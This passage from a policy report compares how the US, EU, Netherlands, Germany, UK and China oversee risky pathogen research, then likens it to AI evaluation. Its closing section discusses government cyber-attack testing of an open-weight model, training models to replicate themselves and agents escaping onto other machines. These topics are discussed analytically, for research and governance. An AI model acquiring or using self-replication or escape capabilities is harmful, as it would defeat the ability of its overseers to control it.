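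They turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the government had set up in 2005. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the board unanimously advised in December 2011 against publishing the papers unless the authors removed parts of the methods. It also wanted a way to give the missing parts to researchers with a legitimate need. This plan for tiered disclosure lasted about three months.

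But the government had no legal means of keeping the removed parts secret. A 1985 presidential directive, which later administrations reaffirmed, makes classification the mechanism for controlling federally funded basic research, and nobody had classified the two studies. Anyone can also request unclassified documents the government holds under the Freedom of Information Act, unless an exemption applies.

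When the board met again in early 2012, partial publication was no longer an option, so members had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the meeting through Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose office had funded the research, argued for publication. Imperiale was persuaded that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. In March the board recommended publishing revised versions of both papers, though the Dutch team still faced an export licence requirement at home.

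A month later, a new charter removed the board's power to review particular experiments. The board still advised on general policy, but the United States no longer had a standing panel to review disputed papers.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, and later extended it to about a year. The halt covered laboratory work but not publication of the two papers. It was feasible because so few laboratories were in the field. Imperiale puts the number doing the riskiest gain-of-function research at perhaps a dozen worldwide.

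### Rules attached to grants, 2012 to 2017

While the board was reversing its advice, the government issued its first policy on "dual use research of concern". The policy moved the main review from the finished paper to the proposal. It covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The researcher made a first assessment and, if necessary, agreed with the funding agency on a plan to reduce the risk. A second policy, in 2014, required institutions to set up review committees and monitor compliance.

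These plans could restrict where and how a researcher presented the results, or ask for voluntary redactions. In extreme cases, the agency could refuse funding, withdraw it or make classification a condition of the grant. According to the National Academies, by 2017 no agency had told the White House that it had used voluntary redaction in such a plan. Perhaps few projects needed it, or agencies wanted to avoid repeating the H5N1 dispute.

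The health department added a separate framework for H5N1 in 2013. One of its funding criteria was that researchers expected to share the information broadly so that it could benefit global health. By that criterion, an experiment too dangerous to publish was a poor candidate for funding. This approach is more practical than redaction because officials can apply it before the dangerous knowledge exists, although they must predict the result.

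In 2014 attention shifted from misuse to accidents. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had possibly been exposed to anthrax, and staff found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storeroom on the NIH campus. The CDC had also shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. That July, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and issued a statement calling for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Virologists responded with a statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards. Hundreds of scientists signed each statement.

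Lipsitch and Kawaoka disagreed about the benefits of the research as well as the risks. Lipsitch argued that laboratory findings could mislead the people who watch for new pandemics, because a mutation that had crippled a common flu strain in the laboratory later helped the same strain as it evolved in the wild. Kawaoka replied that the H5N1 work had already produced useful evidence, for instance that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

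A few months after the Cambridge meeting, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses. The pause did not apply to papers about completed work, but it stopped some experiments that officials later judged to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to suspend all laboratory work on seasonal flu, according to Undark, although he was not proposing to create a new virus.

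The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" before funding them. The White House had issued guidance that January recommending the same publication terms as the 2012 policy. The reviewers were anonymous, and outsiders could learn little about how they reached decisions.

One applicant described the process to Undark, also anonymously. The applicant's team had inserted mutations found in nature into a weakened version of the original Covid-19 virus, and in February 2022 it applied to NIH for money to study why the altered virus spread better. NIH sent the proposal for special review over the team's objections. The team had no template for the safety documents and did not submit them until January 2024. The committee rejected the proposal that July, partly because so much time had passed that the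 results might no longer be useful. This is one disappointed applicant's account, but it shows how delay during a review can contribute to a rejection.

### The 2024 policy and the order that displaced it

The biosecurity board began discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to deal with the pandemic. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that Covid-19 had strengthened the argument for extending oversight to more viruses. Covid-19 killed only a tiny fraction of the people infected, so rules aimed at the most lethal pathogens could miss a similar virus.

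In May 2024 the Biden administration merged the earlier policies into one. The new policy required special review for more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research institutions, warned its members to expect substantially more projects for their committees to evaluate.

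Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), calling it much clearer than the old guidance but complaining that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. In an article summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, other experts considered the policy the clearest set of rules in the world for such research. But they wanted Congress to extend it to privately funded work and asked for rules on AI tools that could help design dangerous microbes.

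The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until the policy was revised or replaced. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to do this, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

NIH carried out the suspension in June 2025. It ended support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. Researchers had less than two weeks to report any other projects that met the definition, as the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* noted.

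Many of the suspended projects had little to do with pandemics. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The group also reported that an NIH deputy director had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter.

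### The policy of July 20, 2026

In its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) replaced a system of review with a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work. The ban covers research with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms" built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
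2. weakening a useful immune response or the protection that a vaccine gives
3. making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as heavy trade losses or a surge of patients that impairs the health system. The definition explicitly allows an information hazard to count as such a consequence.

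The seven outcomes closely match the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy, but the list of 15 agents is gone, so the outcomes now apply to any biological agent. An experiment that meets the definition also cannot receive any federal money, whereas under the earlier policy it might have gone ahead with a plan for reducing the risk.

#### Who decides

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work with a non-trivial likelihood of leading to one of the outcomes. It can still receive funding after review. The researcher first assesses whether the proposal falls into this category and attests to the answer in writing. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. Once an agency is considering the proposal, the committee and the researcher must also write a plan that changes the experiment itself,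 and not just its containment, so that no dangerous gain of function takes place.

The plan then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in an expedited review for an emergency or a critical national security need. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work did not qualify.

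The 90-day target would not have shortened most of the Covid-19 applicant's wait, because the 90 days start only when the review body receives the documents. The team spent almost two years getting to that point, and the committee then took about six months.

The body's independence is also limited. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside other experts, and the agencies make the final grant decisions. But it clearly improves on the anonymous committee of 2017, because the government must name its members, the members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish an annual report.

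#### Penalties and foreign research

Researchers who find that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules, or any researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result, can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. An individual's violation may also count against the institution. Grant terms must make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue over false statements made to obtain its money.

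The policy separately bans funding for life-science research in a "country of concern", or by an institution or individual of concern outside the United States. This ban covers even harmless work. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries must publish the lists of entities of concern. For other foreign research that could pose a threat, agencies must check that local oversight meets American standards.

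#### What journals have to do

The provisions on publication are mostly advisory. The government suggests that journals consider special procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors consider reviewing it more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify such work, the authors must describe their precautions and any limits on information that came with the grant. A risk-reduction plan can also require researchers to warn a publisher before submitting a manuscript.

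These grant conditions in the policy bind researchers but not journals. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the policy is not meant to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Journals have more official advice on dangerous papers than they did in 2011, but they still decide for themselves whether to publish.

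### Research done only on a computer

The policy still allows federal money to pay for computational work, including building biological models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House chose to monitor computational work instead of banning funding for it. The science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where AI and biology meet.

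The exemption for computational work makes sense because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and a ban on biological software would restrict a great deal of vaccine and drug research. But the exemption fits poorly with the policy's concern about information hazards. A researcher could use federal money to design a more transmissible virus and publish the design without violating the policy. The ban would stop a colleague from building the virus with a federal grant, but it might not stop someone with private money or bad intentions.

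The remaining protection would have to come from suppliers of the physical materials. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. The July policy does not include this requirement.

### The arguments over the new policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Bhattacharya presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Bhattacharya argues that some research is too risky to pursue and that everyone who conducts or funds research should be responsible for assessing its danger. The separate review body also addresses an old complaint, that agencies review research they fund. At the 2012 H5N1 meeting, for example, the officials who had funded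 the work urged its publication. Bhattacharya said agencies will no longer mark their own homework, according to a *Science* report translated by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

ASPR also claims, much less convincingly, that the policy turns several complex and subjective policies into one clear standard. The policy bans work that poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome but allows grants for work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, and it gives no numbers or examples to define either term. A footnote adds that benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm, but doesn't explain how this fits with a ban.

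*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who favours strict rules, as saying that the ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. She also said, as 虎嗅网 reports, that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. There is a penalty for failing to recognise an unexpected result, so a cautious university will tend to avoid any research close to what the policy restricts.

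Others doubt that a ban was necessary. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that stopping such broad categories of work would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told the infectious disease news service CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what specific gap the new committee was supposed to fill.

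The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence that the critics' fears are realistic, though NIH suspended them under the 2025 order, before the new policy existed. Some may fare better now, because the July policy provides a route to review that the order lacked. That will depend largely on how reviewers read "significant negative societal consequences". An experiment that makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug plainly produces the third outcome on the list, but it is far from obvious that a disease that spreads slowly meets the requirement for societal consequences. NIH also halted studies of antibodies against deadly viruses that did not use the pathogens directly, and those are even harder to fit into the definition.

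### Have the guidance and the lists appeared?

The policy is dated July 20, 2026, but the White House released it on July 28. It set a deadline of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance for institutions and the lists of entities of concern. Depending on the starting date, the review body was due on October 18 or 26, and the guidance and lists on November 17 or 25.

All those dates have passed, but in early December there was still no clear public sign of NIH's guidance, the lists or the review body's membership. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the flagged research as paused.

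The agencies may have an excuse for missing the 120-day deadline for guidance, because another passage of the policy allows 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027. But NIH promised guidance within 120 days in its official notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gives no second deadline for the review body or the lists.

The old suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review body are both in place, so projects that NIH paused in mid-2025 have waited well over a year for a decision about whether they are dangerous. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their own committees and train researchers, but it is hard to train people in rules that the agencies haven't explained. Without the lists, universities cannot be sure which foreign partners will make them lose their funding.

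### Why privately funded research is largely outside the rules

The executive branch can attach conditions to its own grants, but it needs a law from Congress to impose them on a laboratory that takes no federal money. Every policy since 2012 has therefore worked mainly through funding. According to the first footnote of the July policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. A group of agencies is to explore the options.

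Boston University faced criticism in 2022 over a coronavirus experiment. Its officials said federal rules did not cover the study because the government had not funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

The new policy would change such a case only slightly. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must now check all their research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded work that qualifies to their main federal funder once a year. The government "strongly" encourages them to stop dangerous projects but doesn't order them to. A company without federal grants doesn't have to report. The government gives it the same encouragement and warns that ignoring it may affect the company's chances of getting federal money later, which matters little if the company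 doesn't plan to apply.

Private laboratories are subject to some regulation. Laws passed after the anthrax letters of 2001 require anyone who works with listed pathogens to register and undergo background checks, and some experiments need approval in advance. But these laws cover only the handling of those pathogens, and the National Academies found that they contain no requirements about publishing results.

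Congress has considered going further. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full Senate that September, grew out of an earlier bill that would have created an independent board appointed by the president. According to Undark, that version would have barred federal funding for research that might make certain pathogens more dangerous unless the board approved it. This would have given outside reviewers a veto instead of an advisory role, and a statute is harder to replace than a White House policy. But the earlier bill too covered only federally funded research, so a company paying for the same experiment itself would not have needed the board's permission to do the work or publish it.

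## How do other countries oversee dual-use biology?

The United States oversees risky biology mostly through grants. The Dutch government acted more directly in 2012, when it told Ron Fouchier that his H5N1 paper contained controlled technology and that he needed an export licence to send it to *Science*, an American journal. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), no European government had done this with a scientific manuscript before.

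### A flu paper as an export

The Dutch government relied on a 2009 EU regulation on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The regulation's control list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing or producing them. Emailing listed technology to someone outside the EU counted as an export. Sending instructions for making H5N1 spread through the air could therefore require a licence, as sending the virus itself would. Anyone who did so without a licence, deliberately or through severe negligence, risked six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

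Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen, reports that many Dutch officials wanted to stop publication of Erasmus MC's bird flu research but had no legal means other than the licence requirement. In parliament, a Socialist member called the requirement scientific censorship. The Tweede Kamer's *VAO vogelgrieponderzoek Erasmus MC* (2012) records that Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, replied that publication was not banned but needed a licence, which the government might well grant.

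The government held a meeting of experts in The Hague on April 23, 2012. Fouchier applied for the licence the next day, under protest, and received it three days later. The official letter, Bleker's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cites the American biosecurity board's advice in favour of publication and the American government's decision to follow it. A refusal would have kept the methods out of print, but people abroad already had them, because *Science* had received the paper in 2011 and the American board had read a revised version in March. Fouchier had also announced the main result at a conference in Malta.

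#### The court rulings

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, went to court to establish that the paper had never needed a licence. It relied on two exemptions in the regulation, for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". The regulation defines basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

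According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Fouchier argued that the project sought the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. He also said that techniques for modifying flu viruses had been in print since 2000 and that the mutations had appeared in earlier pandemics. The foreign ministry answered that the individual experiments had practical aims even if the project as a whole did not, and that known methods had produced new results.

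In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry. It interpreted the exemptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The judges considered making H5N1 airborne a practical goal, and held that scientists could not decide whether their own research was basic. They also found that the work was not already public, because the team had made choices that led to new results. They accepted that licensing could delay publication and harm science, but gave priority to monitoring dangerous technology.

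The court's reasoning on basic research goes too far. Most laboratory experiments are meant to make something happen, so a judge who looks for a practical goal in each one will count very little as basic research. But as van der Bruggen pointed out, Fouchier had weakened the case by describing the work elsewhere as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. Fouchier had applied for one and received it without conditions, so there was no damage to remedy, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The government still considered its approach vindicated, and van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers still had to ask for a licence. To get a ruling on whether the government can require one, a researcher would have to sue before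 applying, or apply and be refused, and either could delay a paper for years.

#### Who should have decided?

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that both offices belong to the government and that dual use covers more than exports.

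Enemark objects that the government could only permit full publication or forbid it. He proposes a "permit for targeted export" that would let researchers send their complete findings to named scientists. The government would also send the findings to every member state of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could accuse it of hiding weapons research. This would undo much of the confidentiality, because more than 180 states belong to the treaty.

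Someone would also have to approve the recipients of targeted permits. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that in 2012 no authority was able and willing to decide who should get the full H5N1 papers, since one laboratory was Dutch and the journal was international. European law already allows licences that name a recipient, so the harder problem is finding a body that scientists and governments in several countries would trust to choose the recipients.

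### The EU rules today

In 2021, the European Union replaced its 2009 Dual-Use Regulation with a new one that kept the same approach to research. The control list issued in November 2025, *EU list of dual use items* (2025), repeats the exemptions for basic research and public information. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no changes to the general notes that contain these exemptions.

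The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), non-binding guidance for research organisations, explains how to check a planned publication. The researcher first checks whether the work involves anything on the EU dual-use control list. If it does, the researcher looks for "required" technology, meaning the specific information that gives an item its listed properties. General descriptions of a process usually don't qualify. A whole paper rarely will, but a few passages might, and only those need a licence. The researcher then considers whether an exemption applies.

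The Commission suggests judging whether research is basic by its technology readiness level, on a nine-point scale that NASA invented for space technology. Results from levels 1 and 2 generally count as basic, levels 3 and 4 need individual judgement, and anything higher does not qualify. Industry funding makes the exemption less likely to apply. The scale suits virus research poorly. Fouchier's ferret experiments tested an idea in the laboratory, which probably puts them at level 3, so an official would still have to decide the hardest case.

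The public-domain exemption covers only information that is already public, so researchers cannot escape the controls by publishing. Posting listed technology online without a licence may break the law. Under American export rules, by contrast, a decision to publish can remove the controls on most such research, as the National Academies explained in 2017.

Choosing a European journal would not help much either. Van der Bruggen thought in 2015 that a paper in a Dutch journal formally needed no licence, but the current definition of an export includes making technology available electronically to people outside the EU. In the Commission's example of an article for an American journal, the author can't use the general licence that covers exports of that technology to the United States, because readers everywhere will see the article. The Commission advises the author to ask the national authority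 about removing the controlled passages or restricting access to them, and to apply for an individual licence if neither is feasible.

These controls apply regardless of who funds the research, which closes the largest gap in the American system, but they can miss viruses that are not on the control list. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the 2013 ruling would not affect planned work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because the list did not include it (*Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). Member states can require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, but officials would first have to know that the research existed.

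Enforcement is also weak. Customs officers can't inspect an email at the border, so the system depends on researchers to recognise controlled information and report it. Of the 21 member states that replied to a Commission survey in 2011, only a few had ever received an application for a transfer of this kind, and about half had no experience of enforcing the rules, according to the Joint Research Centre. Héau (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, still found difficulties in applying export controls at universities and called for more awareness of them.

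In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would regulate biological materials more closely. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in April 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *European biotech act* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* describes mandatory screening, record-keeping and reporting for "biotechnology products of concern". The proposal's list covers sensitive technologies and synthetic genetic sequences, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee. These duties apply to products, so they would make a published recipe harder to follow but would not restrict the paper itself.

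### Germany and the United Kingdom

German researchers must follow the same export rules, but Germany handles most questions about dual-use research through advice. Its constitution guarantees freedom of research, which makes it difficult to justify requiring approval before publication. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, favoured biosecurity legislation and a national commission for researchers to consult. That year the German Research Foundation and the national academy, the Leopoldina, instead set up a joint committee. According to *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*, the committee writes recommendations and helps universities and institutes put them into practice.

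Many institutions now have committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. Scientists can ask them about a risky project or paper, and the committees may advise changing or delaying publication. They know the work and can respond before it is finished, which an export office usually can't. But they depend on researchers to come forward, and researchers at a company without such a committee have nobody to ask.

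The United Kingdom divides oversight of dual-use biology among several bodies. Any public or private laboratory that genetically modifies microbes must assess the risks and notify the safety regulator, which must consent to the most dangerous work. A 2001 anti-terrorism law requires laboratories to tell the government if they hold listed pathogens. Major public and charitable funders also ask applicants to consider how others could misuse their results, though this affects only research they fund.

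Britain kept the EU's dual-use controls, including both research exemptions, when it left the Union. Its Export Control Act 2002 also bars ministers from using their powers under the Act to restrict ordinary scientific communication, or to stop people making information public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. A British minister who used those powers against a paper like Fouchier's would therefore have to justify the restriction itself.

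### China's Biosecurity Law

China's Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, mainly regulates who may do experiments. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval for the work or register it. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories. Experiments with highly pathogenic microbes need a high-level laboratory and permission from health or agriculture officials. The International Bar Association's *Blurred lines* describes this system as centralised approval and reporting, although provincial authorities can also grant permission for these experiments.

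The law applies to companies as well as universities, whoever funds them. Fines for prohibited research range from 1 million to 10 million yuan, and may be higher if the offender made a large profit. Officials can also bar the people responsible from the field.

National rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, also require universities, institutes and companies doing sensitive research to have an ethics committee. For a short list of activities, including creating new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment, outside experts must review the committee's decision. A further regulation took effect in May 2026, but it covers clinical research on new biomedical technologies, so it is more about protecting patients than controlling dangerous pathogens.

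China's Biosecurity Law creates no general review of dual-use papers before publication. The country's export controls do cover listed pathogens and related technology, so sending a method abroad may need a licence, as it did in the Netherlands. The state can also intervene without such a procedure, as it did in March 2020, when officials required universities to get central approval before publishing research on the origin of the Covid-19 virus. Such an order is quick, but outsiders can't tell whether its purpose is to protect the public from a dangerous method or to spare the government embarrassment.

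### What international agreements add

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so states may keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities that peaceful work justifies. The convention can support both restricting and allowing publication, because Article III forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. Enemark points out that withholding methods could look like a breach of Article X, or even a cover for a weapons programme.

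No inspectors check whether states comply. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and in 2022 the member states set up a working group that took up the issue again. During the H5N1 dispute, a Dutch member of parliament asked the government to seek an international verification mechanism, and Bleker said the request matched existing policy. Such a mechanism would mainly detect secret weapons work and would not settle whether a journal should publish an openly conducted experiment.

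UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, has affected publication more directly. It requires every state to control exports of materials that could help make biological weapons. The Haarlem court cited the resolution when it refused to let researchers classify their own work as basic research.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise. In February 2012, at the request of the Netherlands and the United States, it convened a meeting on the H5N1 studies, according to a Tweede Kamer (2012) letter. The participants recommended full publication, although the American biosecurity board was still recommending cuts to the papers. Many participants studied influenza and were judging the papers' value for public health, so they unsurprisingly saw the benefits more clearly. In 2022 the WHO published a non-binding global framework on dual-use research, asking governments, funders, institutions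 and publishers to share responsibility from the planning of a project to the release of its results.

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 give scientists ten principles for codes of conduct. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies wrote them together. One principle asks scientists and journals to balance the benefits of publishing against possible harm. Chinese and American experts agreed on this wording while relations between their governments were poor, probably in part because it does not require anyone to withhold research.

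The Dutch code of conduct, adopted in 2007, suggests how much such principles can achieve. Van der Bruggen recalled that Fouchier sat on its advisory board and used the code when planning the H5N1 project. It prompted reflection but could not settle whether that experiment was acceptable.

### The rules compared

| Jurisdiction or instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Who decides | Power over publication | Reach over private funding |
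|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU export law, including the Netherlands | Binding | Sending listed technology outside the EU | National licensing authority | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Full |
| Germany, in addition to EU law | Advisory | Research that others could misuse | Researchers, advised by ethics committees | Advice only | Limited in practice |
| United Kingdom | Binding laboratory and export rules; grant conditions | Genetic modification, listed pathogens or listed exports | Safety regulator, ministers and funders | Through export licences, with protection for scientific communication | Full, except for grant conditions |
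| China | Binding | Risk level of the research or pathogen | Health, agriculture and science authorities; ethics committees | Through export licences and direct orders | Full |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding on states, without verification | Weapons purposes and assistance to weapons makers | Each state | Only through national law | Only through national law |
| WHO framework and Tianjin guidelines | Voluntary | Risk of misuse | Institutions, funders, journals and scientists | Advice only | Advice only |

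### Did strict rules move research abroad?

If research moves to the most permissive country, strict national rules might not make the world safer. The evidence is too weak to show whether this has happened.

The best map of the field is *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The researchers trained a classifier to search PubMed, a database of about 37 million biomedical papers, for gain-of-function studies of pathogens and for loss-of-function studies, which weaken pathogens. They estimated that about 7,000 papers published between 2000 and mid-2022 fitted their definition, and experts examined a sample of 488 in detail.

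Researchers at American institutions contributed to about 53% of the papers and researchers at Chinese institutions to about 21%. Many papers count towards more than one country, because 67% involved several institutions. American institutions collaborated with Chinese institutions more often than with those in any other foreign country.

These figures are quite uncertain. In one test the classifier found about 80% of the relevant papers, but in another only 58% of the papers it flagged met the definition. The search missed papers in other languages and companies' unpublished experiments. Loss-of-function studies were also nearly twice as common as gain-of-function studies, so the national shares are a poor measure of who does the most dangerous work. Only 2% of the papers involved infecting ferrets, as the H5N1 experiments did.

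The country shares also combine more than two decades of research, so they can't show whether work moved after a rule changed. A better test would compare how many papers on the affected viruses each country produced before, during and after the American funding pause of 2014 to 2017, allowing for the delay between an experiment and its publication. Even that might miss a real effect. If only about a dozen laboratories do the riskiest work, as Imperiale estimated, a single team's move would matter but barely change the totals.

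Other evidence suggests that rules may discourage research without moving it abroad. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak*, a 2025 review, argues that cautious regulation and public hostility deter scientists from studying altered flu viruses, but it does not measure the effect. Fouchier's lawyers told the Haarlem court that no other EU country would have required a licence, which would have given scientists a reason to work elsewhere. The judges dismissed this as hypothetical. Fouchier stayed in Rotterdam and planned experiments on H7N9, so in his case the rule allowed a switch to another virus instead of a move abroad.

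A laboratory that moves abroad may still have to follow its funder's rules. The terms of the Rotterdam team's American funding required foreign recipients to follow NIH policies and relevant American regulations, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But the July 2026 policy cuts off federal money to laboratories in countries of concern, and those laboratories can continue without such conditions if they find other funding.

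## How far does the comparison between pathogens and AI models hold?

The H5N1 dispute concerned viruses that scientists had made more transmissible, and the American policy of July 2026 also targets experiments that make an agent more dangerous. Most of the AI tests, by contrast, used models that anyone could already download. Scoring a released model is closer to surveillance, in which health officials sample viruses already in circulation, while training a model to replicate better is closer to gain-of-function work.

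| | Gain-of-function work on a pathogen | Scoring a released model | Training a model to replicate better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it create a danger? | Yes, if it succeeds | Hardly, since the weights are public | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Cost of repeating it | High | Low | Low once the weights are out |
| Can an accident spread? | Yes, from person to person | Only if the agent escapes and finds suitable machines | Yes, and the escaped copy spreads better |
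| Use to defenders | Disputed | Shows what attackers can already do | Warns of what attackers could build |
| Can a rule define it in advance? | Partly | Fairly easily | By its purpose, but hardly by its effects |
| Main government lever | Grants | Very little | Very little |

### Creating a danger or measuring one

Governments already carry out this kind of surveillance on AI models. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), four days before the planned release of the model's weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

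The governments' assessment gives scores and milestones but no working attack. An attacker could learn from it that Kimi K3 is a better choice than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models. But one of the tests was a public benchmark, so the attacker could have learned that without the assessment.

The comparison with surveillance is weaker for research that builds harnesses. Unlike a flu virus, which spreads whether or not anyone studies it, a model's weights do nothing until somebody runs them. A team that builds a harness doesn't change the weights, but the harness may let people do things with the model that nobody could do before, in which case the team has created part of the danger it is measuring.

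Strengthening a model's dangerous capabilities resembles serial passage, a standard method in virology. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes how researchers transfer a virus from one group of animals or cells to the next so that it adapts to its host. Fouchier used this method on H5N1. Someone who repeatedly trained a model on its own successful attempts at replication would apply similar selection, with a similar risk of producing something that did not exist before.

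Researchers have a reason to take that risk. Matthew Aliota, a virologist at the University of Minnesota, told Undark that scientists can either wait for more dangerous strains to dominate or identify the mutations first and watch for them. Researchers often learn less from safer experiments. Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University wanted to test whether certain mutations helped H7N9 flu spread between ferrets. After a three-year review, NIH would allow only work on a weakened strain, and Sutton still doesn't know the answer. RepliBench has a similar limitation because it tests the parts of replication separately.

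### Repeating the work, and accidents

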